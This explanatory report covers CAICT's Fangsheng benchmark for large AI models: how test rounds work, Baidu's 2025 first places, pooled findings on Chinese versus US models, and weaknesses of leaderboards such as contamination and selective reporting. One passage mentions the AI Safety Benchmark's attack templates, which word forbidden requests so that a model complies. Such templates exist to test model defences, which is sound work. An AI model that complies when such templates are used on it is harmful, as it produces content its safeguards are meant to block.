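# Published results of the Fangsheng benchmark for Chinese AI models

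## What Fangsheng is and how a test round works

Fangsheng (方升) is a system for testing and comparing large AI models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a Chinese state research institute, has used it to test Chinese and foreign models in repeated rounds since 2024. The name means "square sheng", and a sheng is an old Chinese measure of volume. In English, the system is also called FactTesting.

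CAICT sits under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which is responsible for telecommunications and much of China's industrial policy. The institute publishes research, drafts technical standards and tests products, but is not itself a regulator. Its *人工智能产业发展研究报告（2025年）* (2026), a survey of the AI industry, argues that long-running benchmark tests can give policymakers data for steering the industry, and gives the example of measuring how Chinese models compare with foreign ones. The intended audience therefore includes officials as well as the companies that build models and the customers who choose between them.

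CAICT often works through an industry alliance, the AIIA (中国人工智能产业发展联盟). For example, according to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a companion report on AI safety, the institute drafted a set of safety commitments in December 2024 and issued them through the alliance, and 22 companies have since signed. Fangsheng is also linked to both bodies. Wei Kai, head of the "overall group", presented the results for the first quarter of 2025 at the alliance's plenary meeting in Nanjing on 9 April 2025. Baidu Geek Talk's *What Do the Latest AIIA FactTesting Benchmarks Reveal*, a post from the company whose models came first in those results, credits the alliance with building the system. But CAICT writes that it built Fangsheng itself, and labels the scores as its own data. Most likely, CAICT runs the tests and the alliance provided the platform for announcing this round. Neither account makes clear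 whether alliance members take part in the testing.

### The four parts

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Every model does the same tasks and is marked by the same rule, so differences in score should come from the models themselves. Two well-known benchmarks are MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions from school and university subjects, and GSM8K, which has arithmetic problems at primary-school level. CAICT considers both too easy to show the limits of current models. Fangsheng is broader than these question sets, and CAICT describes it as a system of indicators, test methods, datasets and tools.

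Fangsheng's indicators are the abilities it scores. CAICT's summary chart of Fangsheng results covers language, multimodal tasks (images and video as well as text), agents (programs in which a model plans a job and carries it out with tools) and embodied intelligence (models that control robots). The abilities on the chart include instruction following, multilingual skill, basic reasoning, deep research, scene recognition and planning.

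Test methods determine how a question reaches the model and who or what marks the reply. CAICT says testers across the field combine automatic marking with human judgement, because automatic marking alone misses qualities such as creativity. It cites LMArena, a site where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. This description does not make clear what mixture Fangsheng uses.

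The datasets are the questions, and the tools are the software that sends them out, collects the replies and computes the scores. CAICT credits three open-source packages, Evals, OpenCompass and VLMEvalKit, with making testing faster and broader. It does not say whether Fangsheng runs on any of them.

The April 2025 announcement ranked language models separately on basic ability and reasoning ability, so these are the indicators that matter most in public. Basic ability means general language skill. HKU Business School's *General Language Capability Evaluation Datasets* describes a separate set of tests at the University of Hong Kong, but its open questions, translation and multi-turn conversations give a fair idea of what basic ability covers. A sample task would be to summarize a Chinese news report in two English sentences.

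Reasoning ability means solving problems that take several steps. Suppose a shop cuts a price by 20 per cent and later raises the new price by 20 per cent. A model that merely matches the two percentages will answer that the price is back where it started. The correct answer takes two multiplications, 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96, so the price ends up 4 per cent lower. (Both sample tasks are illustrations and do not come from Fangsheng's question bank.)

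The split made sense when the rankings came out. CAICT's *人工智能发展报告（2024年）* (2024) singles out OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, which OpenAI had trained to work through intermediate steps before answering. This brought large gains in science and mathematics, though CAICT still found the model weak on more open-ended problems. Companies began to offer "reasoning models" beside their ordinary ones, and Baidu's two winners of early 2025 were one of each. By the end of that year the distinction had become less clear. CAICT observes that the leading models now combine a thinking and a non-thinking mode and switch between them according to the prompt. A single model can therefore compete under both headings, and its result may depend on which mode the tester switched on.

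### One model's way through a round

The text of CAICT's industry report does not explain how models enter a Fangsheng test round, how testers access them, which questions they use, how they mark the answers or how they combine the marks into one score. It names the benchmark's four parts and includes a diagram of the current version. CAICT also published a research report on benchmark systems in 2024, but its 2026 account does not refer readers to that report for the procedure. The description below is partly inference, informed by other Chinese-language evaluations that explain their steps.

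CAICT probably picks the prominent models itself, though companies may also be able to submit theirs. Its results for December 2025 include GPT-5.2 from OpenAI and Gemini 3 Pro from Google, and neither company had an apparent reason to apply. Baidu's description of the rounds as "monitoring" also suggests that CAICT chooses which models to test.

It is less clear exactly which product it picks. The December 2025 list has entries for "Claude 4.5" and "Qwen3", and each name covers several models of different sizes. The University of Hong Kong's reasoning ranking, *大语言模型推理能力榜* by 蒋, 鲁 and colleagues, is more precise. It puts the setting next to the model's name, showing that Doubao 1.5 Pro was tested in thinking mode and GPT-5 in automatic mode.

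Next, the testers need access to the models. Fangsheng covers both open and closed models, according to Baidu Geek Talk. Anyone can download an open model and run it on their own machines, but a closed model normally stays on its maker's servers, and testers send it questions through an API, which lets one program call another. An earlier Hong Kong evaluation, *中文语境下的人工智能大语言模型评测* by 蒋, 李 and 苗 (2024), used APIs for all 14 models it tested.

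The way a tester handles failed calls can change a model's score. CAICT separately monitors 11 platforms that host the open model DeepSeek-R1. On average, 87.01 per cent of calls to them succeeded in February 2025, rising to 99.36 per cent by September. A tester who counted every failed call as a wrong answer would have cut the model's score by about an eighth in February because of hosting faults. Careful testers repeat failed calls, but CAICT does not explain in the industry report how it handles them.

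CAICT does not give the size of Fangsheng's question bank or explain how it draws questions from it. This is the most important gap in the published information, because if a model has already seen the test questions in its training data (data contamination), its score reflects memory rather than ability. One defence is to draw an unseen set of questions from a large private bank for every run, as the academic framework *LLMEval-3* does with its 220,000 graduate-level questions.

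CAICT uses Fangsheng to plot progress over time, which is difficult for any test that runs for years. Old questions leak, and new ones may be easier or harder than those they replace, so scores could rise because the test got easier rather than because the models improved. Testers can handle this by keeping a core of secret questions from round to round or by calibrating the difficulty of new ones. Without knowing whether CAICT does either, an outsider has more reason to trust a comparison between two models in the same round than a comparison between rounds.

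Questions with one right answer are simple to mark, but an essay or a conversation needs a judge. 蒋, 李 and 苗 used human ratings for general language and safety, and the share of correct answers for academic subjects. CAICT acknowledges in its review of the field that human experts are expensive, and adds that the models now used as cheap substitute judges still have biases. It does not say in that review which judges Fangsheng uses for open-ended answers or how often two of them agree.

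The last step is to combine the marks into an overall score. CAICT reports changes in "comprehensive ability", so it must use some formula, but it does not publish the weights. The Hong Kong reasoning ranking shows how much this step can affect the result. OpenAI's o3 came first in basic logic and Gemini 2.5 Flash came first in reasoning about everyday situations, but Doubao 1.5 Pro came first overall without leading either part. 蒋 and colleagues report the component winners alongside the total, so a reader who cares only about logic can ignore the overall order.

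### From 2024 to version 3.0

Baidu dates the system to 2024 and counts six completed rounds by April 2025, slightly more than one a quarter. CAICT's benchmark testing may have started earlier. In its December 2024 report, CAICT cites results going back to 2023 as evidence that large models worldwide had improved sharply, but does not name the test in that passage.

The system has since expanded. In spring 2025, CAICT planned to add multimodal understanding, text-to-image and text-to-video generation, and a first evaluation of agents that year. By January 2026, it was describing version 3.0, publishing a chart that compared agents with plain models, and including robotics in its overview. CAICT gives no dates for the earlier versions and no list of changes, so it is impossible to tell which version each round used. ITBear's *方升-Code2.0发布* (2026) reported the September 2026 release of Fangsheng-Code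 2.0, a coding benchmark built around real engineering tasks. The "2.0" is the version of the coding benchmark, not of the whole system.

CAICT also says it has published what it calls the industry's first international standard for benchmarking large models, under the English title *Assessment criteria for foundation models Benchmark*. It doesn't name the standards body there, but elsewhere in the same report it lists large-model evaluation among the subjects on which China has led standards at ITU-T, so the standard was probably published there. ITU-T is the standards arm of the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. CAICT's priorities for 2025 include a Chinese industry standard on the general technical requirements for such tests.

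A standard like this can lead testers to describe their work in the same terms, but it is not evidence that anyone outside CAICT has checked a Fangsheng score.

### Other CAICT tests

CAICT runs several other tests of AI systems whose results are easy to mistake for Fangsheng rankings. One is the Trusted AI multimodal evaluation, a graded certification in which examiners compare a model with a written standard and award it a level, without ranking it against other models. CAICT's AI institute launched it in January 2025, using a standard of over 30 indicators that more than 60 organisations had drawn up. The Chinese AI company SenseTime announced in *A First in China* that its SenseNova model had received Level 4+, the highest grade available. SenseNova earned some of its credit for things that a pure test of ability would leave out, such as the range of industries it serves and its ease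 of use.

Any number of models can hold the same level. SenseTime's "first in China" means that no other model had yet received the grade, not that SenseNova beat its rivals on a common set of questions. The company does not report how many others took part.

The AI Safety Benchmark does use a common body of test items, but it tests whether a model will produce harmful content or leak data, while Fangsheng mainly measures what a model can do. A high place in Fangsheng's reasoning ranking therefore doesn't indicate how a model will do on the safety benchmark. CAICT says the collection has more than a million items, with over 80 attack templates, which are ready-made ways of wording a forbidden request so that a model complies. One branch, for models that write code, has more than 15,000 items across nine programming languages. As with Fangsheng, it is unclear who created the benchmark. CAICT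 describes it in one chapter as its own work with more than 30 partners, and in another credits AIIA with launching it.

In its safety report, CAICT puts the rate of hallucination (false or invented output) above 10 per cent for language models and above 30 per cent for multimodal ones. It attributes these figures only to test data from its AI institute and doesn't name a benchmark, so they can't be identified as Fangsheng results.

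AISHPerf tests the hardware and software that AI runs on. It also reached version 3.0, in June 2026, which can cause confusion. The Science and Technology Daily (科技日报) report *中国信通院发布AI Infra运维领域首个评测基准* (2026) describes one of AISHPerf's new components, a test for agents that diagnose faults in computing clusters. Experts drew the test's 103 cases from nearly ten billion maintenance records at the company Infinigence and sorted them into 22 fault areas and three levels of difficulty. CAICT's industry report has no comparable figures for Fangsheng's questions.

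## Which models were tested and how the rankings were released

Most public information about the winners of a Fangsheng round comes from Baidu, a Chinese search company that was one of the winners. Two of its channels for engineers, Baidu Geek Talk and Baidu Tech Salon, posted about the results for the first quarter of 2025. The Baidu Tech Salon post is titled *Release of the 'Fangsheng' Large Model Benchmark Results (Q1 2025)*. Both posts are available in English on BestHub, which condenses and republishes technical articles, so the Chinese originals may have contained details that BestHub cut.

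CAICT has also released results itself, though its January 2026 industry report combines them in charts and does not list them round by round. These are the rounds and sets of results with a public trace:

| Period | Models tested | Abilities | Developers named | Form of release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six rounds since 2024, as of April 2025 | More than 200 in all | Not given by round | None by round | Totals in Baidu's posts | Baidu Geek Talk; Baidu Tech Salon |
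| First quarter of 2025 (probably one of the six) | Not given for the quarter | Basic ability; reasoning | Baidu | Talk at the AIIA meeting on 9 April 2025, then Baidu's posts | Baidu Geek Talk; Baidu Tech Salon |
| Results up to December 2025 | No total given | Basic ability and reasoning; also multimodal tasks, agents and robotics | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Alibaba, among others | CAICT's own charts and data | CAICT |

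No separate ranking was found for the later quarters of 2025 or for 2026. CAICT may still have published some, possibly on the messaging app WeChat, which ordinary search engines cover poorly. Its industry report refers readers to a WeChat post for its safety test of code-writing models. ITBear's account of the newest Fangsheng release, the September 2026 coding benchmark, includes no ranking.

### Six rounds and 200 models

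Neither Baidu post makes clear whether the first quarter of 2025 was the last of the six rounds or a seventh. It was probably one of the six, because Baidu was writing after the results came out and would be unlikely to leave the newest round out of a running total. The schedule weakly supports this too. At one round a quarter from the start of 2024, the first quarter of 2025 would be the fifth round, which is closer to six than to seven.

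The figure of 200 models is also ambiguous. The introduction to the Baidu Geek Talk post connects it with the first-quarter results alone, but the main text of both posts gives it as the total for all the rounds. The total makes more sense, because testing 200 models in one quarter would be a far bigger job than testing about 33 a round, which is a normal size for a broad comparison. An October 2025 ranking in HKU Business School's *Evaluation of Multimodal Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Chinese Contexts* (2025), for example, has 32 places.

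These were probably not 200 different models. In December 2024, CAICT counted nearly 100 foundation models (general-purpose models on which companies build products) that developers worldwide had launched or updated that year. Its count relied on a Stanford University database and on releases by leading companies, so it will have missed some smaller ones, and Fangsheng could also have tested models from 2023. Even so, a total above 200 probably includes several versions of the same model, or counts a model again each time it returned. If 20 leading models took part in all six rounds, for example, counting them each time would account for 120 of the 200 entries.

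### The announcement of 9 April 2025

Wei Kai presented the first-quarter results at AIIA's 14th plenary meeting, in Nanjing. According to both Baidu posts, the company's Wenxin 4.5 came first in basic ability and its Wenxin X1 came first in reasoning. (Wenxin is the model family that Baidu calls ERNIE in English.)

Nothing more is known about the ranking. In the versions of its announcement on BestHub, Baidu does not give scores or margins, name the second-place model, or say how many models competed that quarter.

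It is also unclear which models Baidu beat. Neither post mentions a foreign competitor. In its January 2026 report, CAICT found the leading Chinese language models about level with foreign ones in basic ability but clearly behind in reasoning. If that gap already existed in early 2025, X1 probably did not beat every foreign model, and "first" in reasoning probably means first among Chinese models. In basic ability, "first" could mean either first among Chinese models or first overall.

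The timing may have helped Baidu. It released both models on 16 March, 15 days before the quarter ended and 24 days before the announcement, so CAICT must have tested them within about three weeks unless Baidu gave it early access. New models usually improve on older ones, which gives a company that launches just before a test an advantage over one that launched in the autumn. A rival that launched just after the test had to wait for the next round.

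Baidu presents Wenxin 4.5 as a "native multimodal" model, meaning that it learned from several kinds of input together, such as text and images. But Baidu Tech Salon places both models' wins within the results for language models, so Wenxin 4.5's first place is not evidence that it understands pictures better than its rivals, even though Baidu describes that ability right after the ranking.

Baidu calls X1 the first "deep-thinking" model that uses tools on its own, and lists complex calculation among its strengths. Tools can make some reasoning problems easier, for example by letting a model use a calculator for multiplication instead of working it out in text. It is unknown whether CAICT left the tools on during testing. If it did, part of X1's lead may have come from the tools rather than the model itself.

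### Which developers took part

Baidu is the only developer whose ranking for the first quarter of 2025 is publicly known. CAICT's December 2025 results include GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Gemini 3 Pro from Google, Claude 4.5 from Anthropic and Qwen3 from Alibaba. CAICT tested these models, but the companies did not necessarily apply for testing.

CAICT has almost certainly tested models from other large Chinese developers too. Zhipu, Tencent and iFlytek all appear in the Hong Kong table of October 2025, and a Chinese benchmark with more than 200 entries is very unlikely to omit all three, or to omit DeepSeek. But none of these four companies is known to have announced a Fangsheng ranking, so this report cannot say how their models did.

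Alibaba has publicised a CAICT result, but it is a graded certification like SenseTime's, not a Fangsheng ranking. Alibaba Cloud Native's *Inside Alibaba Cloud's Tongyi Lingma* reports that the company's code model received a 4+, the highest grade, in CAICT's Trusted AI code-model evaluation, announced on 26 June 2024.

According to ITBear, an expert involved in the new coding benchmark said several leading technology companies had agreed to help build its data. The expert did not name the companies, which matters because a company that contributes test questions may later have its own models tested on them.

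### From the meeting to the public

After reporting its two first places, Baidu used its posts to describe what Wenxin 4.5 and X1 can do, where to try them for free, and the company's plans to invest in AI, data centres and cloud computing. Alibaba similarly followed its grade with an interview in which the product's head discussed the assessment, the benefits for business customers and future development.

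Baidu does publish figures for some evaluations. Baidu Tech Salon's *Why Baidu's Wenxin Model Dominates IDC's 2025 Large Model Evaluation* reports that the market research firm IDC assessed twelve models on eight criteria and that Wenxin was the only one with seven perfect scores. This is also promotion, but it shows how many models were tested and leaves open that a rival could have been close behind with six perfect scores. The April posts give no comparable figures. AIIA may have released only the order of the models, Baidu may have chosen not to repeat the scores, or BestHub may have dropped them.

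No independent news report of the April ranking has turned up either. Journalists do cover other rankings of Chinese models, and their reports can include results that a company announcing its own win might leave out. In April 2024, for example, Le reported on a Tsinghua University assessment in the South China Morning Post article *Baidu and Zhipu AI's large language models top Chinese generative AI rankings*. Baidu's Ernie Bot 4.0 and Zhipu's GLM-4 were the best Chinese models, but OpenAI and Anthropic remained ahead overall. The Chinese models did better on tasks involving Chinese text.

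Some press coverage is less balanced. *China's AI Models Rise as Innovation Accelerates* (Liang and Du, 2025), an article in the state-run Science and Technology Daily, reported that ERNIE ranked second in the world and first in China for text in LMArena's user votes. The result suited the article's theme, the rise of Chinese AI. But LMArena publishes its rankings, so readers could look up the models above and below ERNIE.

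Published scores let readers see how far apart models are, as well as their order. For example, the technology site 快科技 (2026), in *中文大模型谁最强*, covered a July 2026 comparison of twelve Chinese models by SuperCLUE, another Chinese benchmark, and gave both the total scores and the weight of each part. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max came first with 71.48 points, closely followed by Moonshot AI's Kimi-K3 with 70.68. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.1-pro was a more distant third with 65.95.

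The weights make it possible to test how much the ranking depends on them. Coding with agents counted for 25 per cent of the total, and Kimi-K3 beat Qwen3.8-Max on it by 75.79 to 68.42. Without coding, Qwen averaged about 72.5 on the other five parts and Kimi about 69.0. If coding had counted for a third of the total, with the other weights reduced in proportion, Kimi would have come first by about a tenth of a point. A buyer who mainly wants a coding model can therefore ignore the overall ranking. The same test isn't possible for Baidu's two first places, because it needs the scores of at least two models.

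Full tables also include results that companies would not advertise. HKU Business School's October 2025 ranking placed Wenxin 4.5 Turbo 23rd with 74 points. This does not contradict the Fangsheng result, because HKU used a different test on a later version of the model, six months afterward. But someone who read only Baidu's own posts about its models would not have learned of the HKU result.

The two first places are probably genuine, since Baidu named the meeting, the date and the presenter, and AIIA could easily have exposed a false claim about results released at its own plenary. The agreement between the two posts adds little, as both come from Baidu. The larger problem is that companies announce wins and keep quiet about the rest, so a record made up of their announcements will be incomplete and consist almost entirely of first places. If each of the six rounds had one ranking for basic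 ability and one for reasoning, there were twelve first places, and the winners of only two are publicly known.

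## What CAICT concluded from the pooled results

CAICT ranks individual models and also combines their scores to track the field as a whole. In its January 2026 industry report, CAICT says the overall ability of leading language models rose 30 per cent between the end of 2024 and December 2025. It attributes the figure to Fangsheng and names nine of the models included, four American and five Chinese. These are the GPT, Gemini, Claude and Qwen models already mentioned, plus Grok-4, DeepSeek V3.2, Doubao-Seed-1.6, Kimi K2 Thinking and Zhipu's GLM4.5. The list confirms that CAICT tested DeepSeek and Zhipu.

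The 30 per cent could mean relative growth or a gain of 30 points. If the leading models averaged 60 out of 100 at the end of 2024, they would have risen to 78 in the first case and 90 in the second. CAICT gives neither the starting score nor the final one. The figure also compares different rounds, so a change in the difficulty of the questions would affect it.

### Level in basic ability, behind in reasoning

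CAICT compares Chinese and foreign models in two charts that track the leading language models over time, one for basic ability (general language skill) and one for reasoning (problems that take several steps). It concludes that the Chinese models are about level with the foreign ones in basic ability but clearly behind in reasoning. It calls reasoning one of the main causes of the gap in overall ability.

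The text accompanying the charts contains no scores, dates or model names. "Clearly behind" could mean five points or 25, and CAICT does not say whether the gap was growing or shrinking. It also does not define "leading". Comparing the average of each country's top five models could give a different result from comparing only the best model from each, especially if one American model was far ahead of the rest.

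The data in these two charts almost certainly come from Fangsheng, although CAICT names only itself as their source and mentions Fangsheng in the captions of two other charts in the report. The two charts appear in the section where CAICT introduces Fangsheng, and they cover basic ability and reasoning, the two headings of the April 2025 rankings.

### Which abilities are improving

A separate chart, which CAICT does tie to Fangsheng, sorts abilities instead of countries. It places each ability according to how well models perform and how fast they are improving:

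| | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|
| **Improving fast** | Planning, physical manipulation | Basic reasoning, deep research, scene recognition, action recognition |
| **Improving slowly** | Autonomous learning, human-machine interaction | Instruction following, multilingual use |

In deep research, an agent plans an investigation, searches for material in several rounds and writes up what it found. OpenAI, Google and Moonshot AI offer deep research products. Scene and action recognition are visual skills. Scene recognition includes telling a kitchen from a workshop, and action recognition includes telling whether a person is lifting a box or putting it down.

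CAICT's account of robotics helps explain why physical manipulation is weak but improving. The robot maker UBTech trained its humanoid robots in a Zeekr car factory, and over several rounds they became about 25 per cent more efficient at moving goods. But a robot's performance can still drop sharply on tasks its training did not cover. The industry thinks it needs at least a million hours of data on real movements, and it has far less.

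Autonomous learning, in which a model improves through its own experience, is weak and slow. CAICT identifies two obstacles. The model has to learn which of its attempts were good without an outside reward, and it needs long-term memory to retain what it learns. A user who corrects a chatbot today may well have to correct it again next week, because the correction does not change the model. CAICT does not explain what it counts as human-machine interaction, the other ability in this group.

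The slow progress in instruction following and multilingual use may be partly a ceiling effect. A model that already follows 95 out of 100 instructions can gain only five more points. If scores are already that high, slow improvement is not a concern.

CAICT also does not describe how it calculated the speed of improvement. Rises from 20 to 30 and from 80 to 90 are both ten points, but the first is a 50 per cent increase and the second only 12.5 per cent. If CAICT used percentages, weak abilities would tend to appear to improve faster. It is also uncertain which abilities are weak, because a low score in planning may just mean that the planning questions were harder.

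### Why reasoning is both a strength and a gap

CAICT counts basic reasoning among the strengths of current models and also finds Chinese models clearly behind in reasoning. These findings can both be true because the first compares reasoning with other abilities, while the second compares Chinese models with foreign ones. For example, if the leading foreign models scored 90 in reasoning and the leading Chinese models scored 80, while both groups scored 50 in planning, reasoning would be the stronger ability for both groups and the only one in which Chinese models were behind.

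The word "basic" probably matters too. Elsewhere in the report, CAICT writes that models worldwide are still poor at complex reasoning. If nearly all the leading models can solve the easier problems, the gap between countries must come mostly from the hard ones. CAICT does not publish scores by difficulty, but two University of Hong Kong studies allow a check of this explanation.

### The same models on easier and harder tasks

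In August 2025, Jiang, Lu and colleagues published *Evaluating the Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models in Chinese-language Contexts*, which tested 36 Chinese and American models on written questions in Chinese. ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro ranked first overall. It scored 93 in thinking mode, just ahead of GPT-5 with 91.5, and Chinese models took six of the top nine places. On this evidence, Chinese models had no deficit in reasoning.

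According to HKU's press release *AI Reasoning and on Chinese Tasks Takes Centre Stage* (2025), 60 per cent of the questions were simple and 40 per cent complex. One common-sense question asks what to call your mother's sister's husband's son's elder brother's mother. She is presumably your aunt, but Chinese has different words for a mother's sister and a father's sister, so the question tests vocabulary as well as logic. Doubao scored 97 on common sense and GPT-5 scored 88. On questions from academic subjects, GPT-5 came first with 98 and Doubao was seventh with 92.

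GPT-5 also lost points because Jiang and colleagues tested it in automatic mode, and it sometimes got a hard question wrong because it had not switched to thinking mode. They had no entry for GPT-5 in thinking mode, the mode in which Doubao ranked first.

In a follow-up that HKU Business School released on 15 October 2025, the team used harder tasks and added GPT-5 in thinking mode. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Advanced AI Reasoning Capabilities in Chinese-Language Contexts*, tested 37 models on mathematics from contests such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. Three former members of the Chinese and Hong Kong olympiad training teams marked the solutions for correctness, logic and originality. The team also tested the 32 models that could process images on questions combining text and pictures, such as how many of the cats in a photo are real.

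American models led both rankings. Doubao did well with pictures, tying for fourth place, but came only 17th in olympiad mathematics with 20 points. The first six places there were all American. The table compares the best model from each country on each set of tasks:

| Tasks | Best Chinese model | Best US model | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning, overall (August) | Doubao 1.5 Pro, thinking: 93 | GPT-5, automatic: 91.5 | −1.5 |
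| Text and pictures (October) | Doubao 1.5 Pro, thinking: 85 | GPT-5, thinking: 91 | 6 |
| Olympiad mathematics (October) | Qwen 3, thinking, and Step R1-V-Mini: 28 | GPT-5, thinking: 48 | 20 |

The addition of GPT-5 in thinking mode explains only a little of this. Without it, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have led the olympiad ranking with 44 points, 16 ahead of the best Chinese models. Two models that appear in both studies show the same pattern. OpenAI's o3 was two points behind Doubao in August, but in October it was two points ahead on pictures and 18 ahead on olympiad problems. Both studies covered Chinese-language use, so a switch to English cannot be the reason either. The most likely explanation is the difficulty of the tasks.

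GPT-5's results show how much the choice of mode can affect a score. In automatic mode it scored 22 on the olympiad problems, less than half its score in thinking mode and below the best Chinese models. A tester who used only automatic mode would have concluded that OpenAI's newest model was behind Alibaba's.

American models do not always do best on hard questions. LLMEval's *Leaderboard* reports results for 59 models on graduate-level questions in 13 academic disciplines. Doubao's thinking model came first with 93.67, Gemini 2.5 Pro third with 91.07 and GPT-5 11th with 87.90. These questions probably depend more on knowledge than olympiad problems do. GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, marked the answers and may have missed some differences between stronger models.

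In the Chinese version of their October study, the Hong Kong team calls advanced reasoning a clear weak point of Chinese models. That supports CAICT's finding if Fangsheng's reasoning questions are more like olympiad problems than like the August questions. The two sets of results are not fully comparable, because CAICT's run to December 2025 and include newer models from both countries. Most plausibly, the best Chinese models in 2025 were about level on ordinary reasoning and well behind on the hardest problems.

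### What CAICT wants the data for

CAICT lists several uses for benchmark tests, including guiding research, helping customers choose products and supporting regulators. Its most ambitious proposal is for officials to use long-running tests to design industrial policy precisely and adjust it as results change.

CAICT does not say which policy should follow from the reasoning gap. Officials might pay for more computing power or for better training data on difficult problems. To choose, they would need to know the gap's size and cause, and the published text gives neither. They would also need to know what kinds of questions the models were asked. An official who read only Hong Kong's August ranking could conclude that Chinese reasoning models needed no help, while the olympiad ranking two months later would suggest that they did.

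CAICT is a state institute, so its incentives differ from those of a company announcing that its own model won. Its finding that Chinese models are behind is more believable because it does not flatter the Chinese industry, though a gap is also a good argument for government support.

### The gap in late 2026

Comparisons from 2026 disagree even more widely. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap between the best Chinese and American models at about 3 per cent, the lowest on record. The firm's estimate had been about 15 per cent earlier in the year and 9 per cent in May. It had fallen to 6 per cent by June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and fell again after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. In April, Caixin Global's *US and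 China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reported that Stanford University's annual AI Index put the gap at 2.7 per cent.

By early December the gap looked far larger. *美国大模型为何再度领先* (祁瑞峰, 2026), a commentary by a Chinese AI entrepreneur, discusses the latest ranking from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came first with 65 points. The best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, came 12th with 47, 28 per cent lower.

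The 3 per cent and the 28 per cent come from different measures, and Artificial Analysis had also changed its test at the end of October, adding real software engineering, scientific research tasks, harder reasoning and more unpublished questions. Chinese models did not become much worse in two months. The same Kimi model had ranked fourth in the world under the previous version. 祁瑞峰 considers the new version more reasonable because completing long and difficult jobs now matters more than answering questions. As in the Hong Kong studies, harder tasks made the American lead look larger.

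Percentages depend on how a test awards its points, a problem that estimates in months avoid. 祁瑞峰 cites the research group Epoch AI, which found that the best Chinese models have been about seven months behind on average, and at times only about four. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that CAISI, a US government body that evaluates AI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models. CAISI's tests covered cybersecurity, software development, mathematics, natural sciences and abstract reasoning. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in November that the lag could reach nine months.

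A lag of seven or eight months is probably the best single estimate for late 2026, though the lag will be shorter for everyday language tasks. In an interview that China Daily quotes, Yu Xiaohui, a former president of CAICT, said Chinese models were broadly comparable with leading foreign ones in basic abilities and sometimes better in Chinese, but weaker in more demanding reasoning and in using tools. This is much the same split that the institute's January charts show.

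## Doubts about leaderboards and the 2026 coding benchmark

In its January 2026 industry report, CAICT lists five weaknesses it finds in model testing worldwide, just before it introduces Fangsheng. It does not say which of them Fangsheng has overcome, so Fangsheng may share them. In September 2026, CAICT released a coding benchmark that addresses some of these weaknesses.

### How a ranking can go wrong

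Most tests still work like exams, according to CAICT, and research on testing models in changing environments has only just begun. In an exam, the model receives a complete question and gives one answer, but at work it may have to notice that an instruction is unclear or recover from a mistake it made ten steps earlier. Two models can differ greatly in those skills and still get the same exam score.

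Tests also become less useful for comparing models as scores rise. The doctoral student Li Yan gives the example of the arithmetic test GSM8K in 雷晶 (2026), *大模型榜单，能不能信？* ("Can large-model leaderboards be trusted?"), an article for the Chinese outlet AIX财经. GSM8K was an important measure of reasoning two or three years earlier, but nearly every mainstream model now scores highly on it. When the leading models all score about 97 per cent, a few badly worded questions can decide their order.

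Replacing worn-out questions is expensive because people have to write and check the answers. CAICT notes that even questions from automatic methods such as AutoEval and AutoCode need human checking. Testers therefore have a reason to use fewer questions, which makes scores less precise, or to keep old ones longer, which makes leaks more likely.

Leaked questions lead to data contamination, and CAICT considers the methods for detecting it immature. Even a small leak can raise a score considerably. If a model could solve 60 per cent of a test's questions without having seen them, but has memorised the answers to a fifth of them, it will score 100 per cent on that fifth and 60 per cent on the rest, or 68 per cent overall. The extra eight points are ten times the gap between the top two models in SuperCLUE's July 2026 ranking.

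Companies can also prepare for a test without its exact questions. Li told 雷晶 that some companies train on the original questions or on close copies with the numbers changed, while others work out which skills the questions test and generate large amounts of similar practice material. A search for copied text might catch the original questions but would probably miss the practice material. The second method is also harder to call cheating, since the model may learn something from it, though probably less than its score suggests.

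CAICT mentions another form of cheating, which is entering someone else's model under a new name. Testers still depend on watermarks, hidden marks that identify a model, to detect this. If they miss it, the wrong developer gets credit in the ranking, and two entries that look separate may be the same model.

CAICT also lists the biases of AI judges such as Prometheus, without describing them. A judge that favors long answers, for example, will score a wordy model above a concise one that is equally correct. Adding more test questions will not help, because the judge will repeat the error on each one.

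The last weakness CAICT lists is distance from real use. It says datasets such as MMLU and AIME, a mathematics contest, concentrate too much on general ability. An accurate ranking based on them can still mislead a hospital or a software company about which model to buy. CAICT's own report states that the coding tool Cursor generates code with 89 per cent accuracy, but it does not name the test or explain what counted as accurate, so a buyer can learn little from the figure.

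### The Llama 4 case and the Chinese press

雷晶 opens with the case of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which took second place in LMArena's user votes in April 2025. But *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an academic paper, found that Meta had privately tested at least 27 variants and published only the best result. The version that developers could download ranked 32nd.

Part of the difference came from style. Meta had tuned the winning variant for conversation, and it wrote long answers full of emoji. When LMArena adjusted for style, the variant fell from second to fifth.

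Picking the best of many variants raises the score even when the variants are equally good and nobody cheats on any question. If luck shifts each variant's score independently with a standard deviation of three points, the best of 27 scores will be about six points too high on average.

There is no evidence that a company has done this with Fangsheng. However, CAICT does not publish rules on how many versions of a model it will test for one company, and the short model names it uses make it hard to check whether customers can buy the version that earned the score.

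雷晶 draws examples of the problems from LMArena, GSM8K, MMLU and C-Eval, a Chinese exam-style test, rather than from Fangsheng. 雷晶 considers independent testing organisations such as SuperCLUE relatively neutral, but points out that they set their own weights and marking rules and are not very transparent about them. This criticism also fits Fangsheng well, because its weights remain unpublished.

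The industry insiders in the article also doubt that high scores lead to useful products. Chen Chu, who works on large models, says developers aim for high leaderboard scores in training, but real business problems often have no single right answer. Zeng Xiaojian, who works on international expansion at an American AI company, compares a leaderboard to a thermometer beside a stove. The thermometer correctly measures the air there, but the rest of the room is colder.

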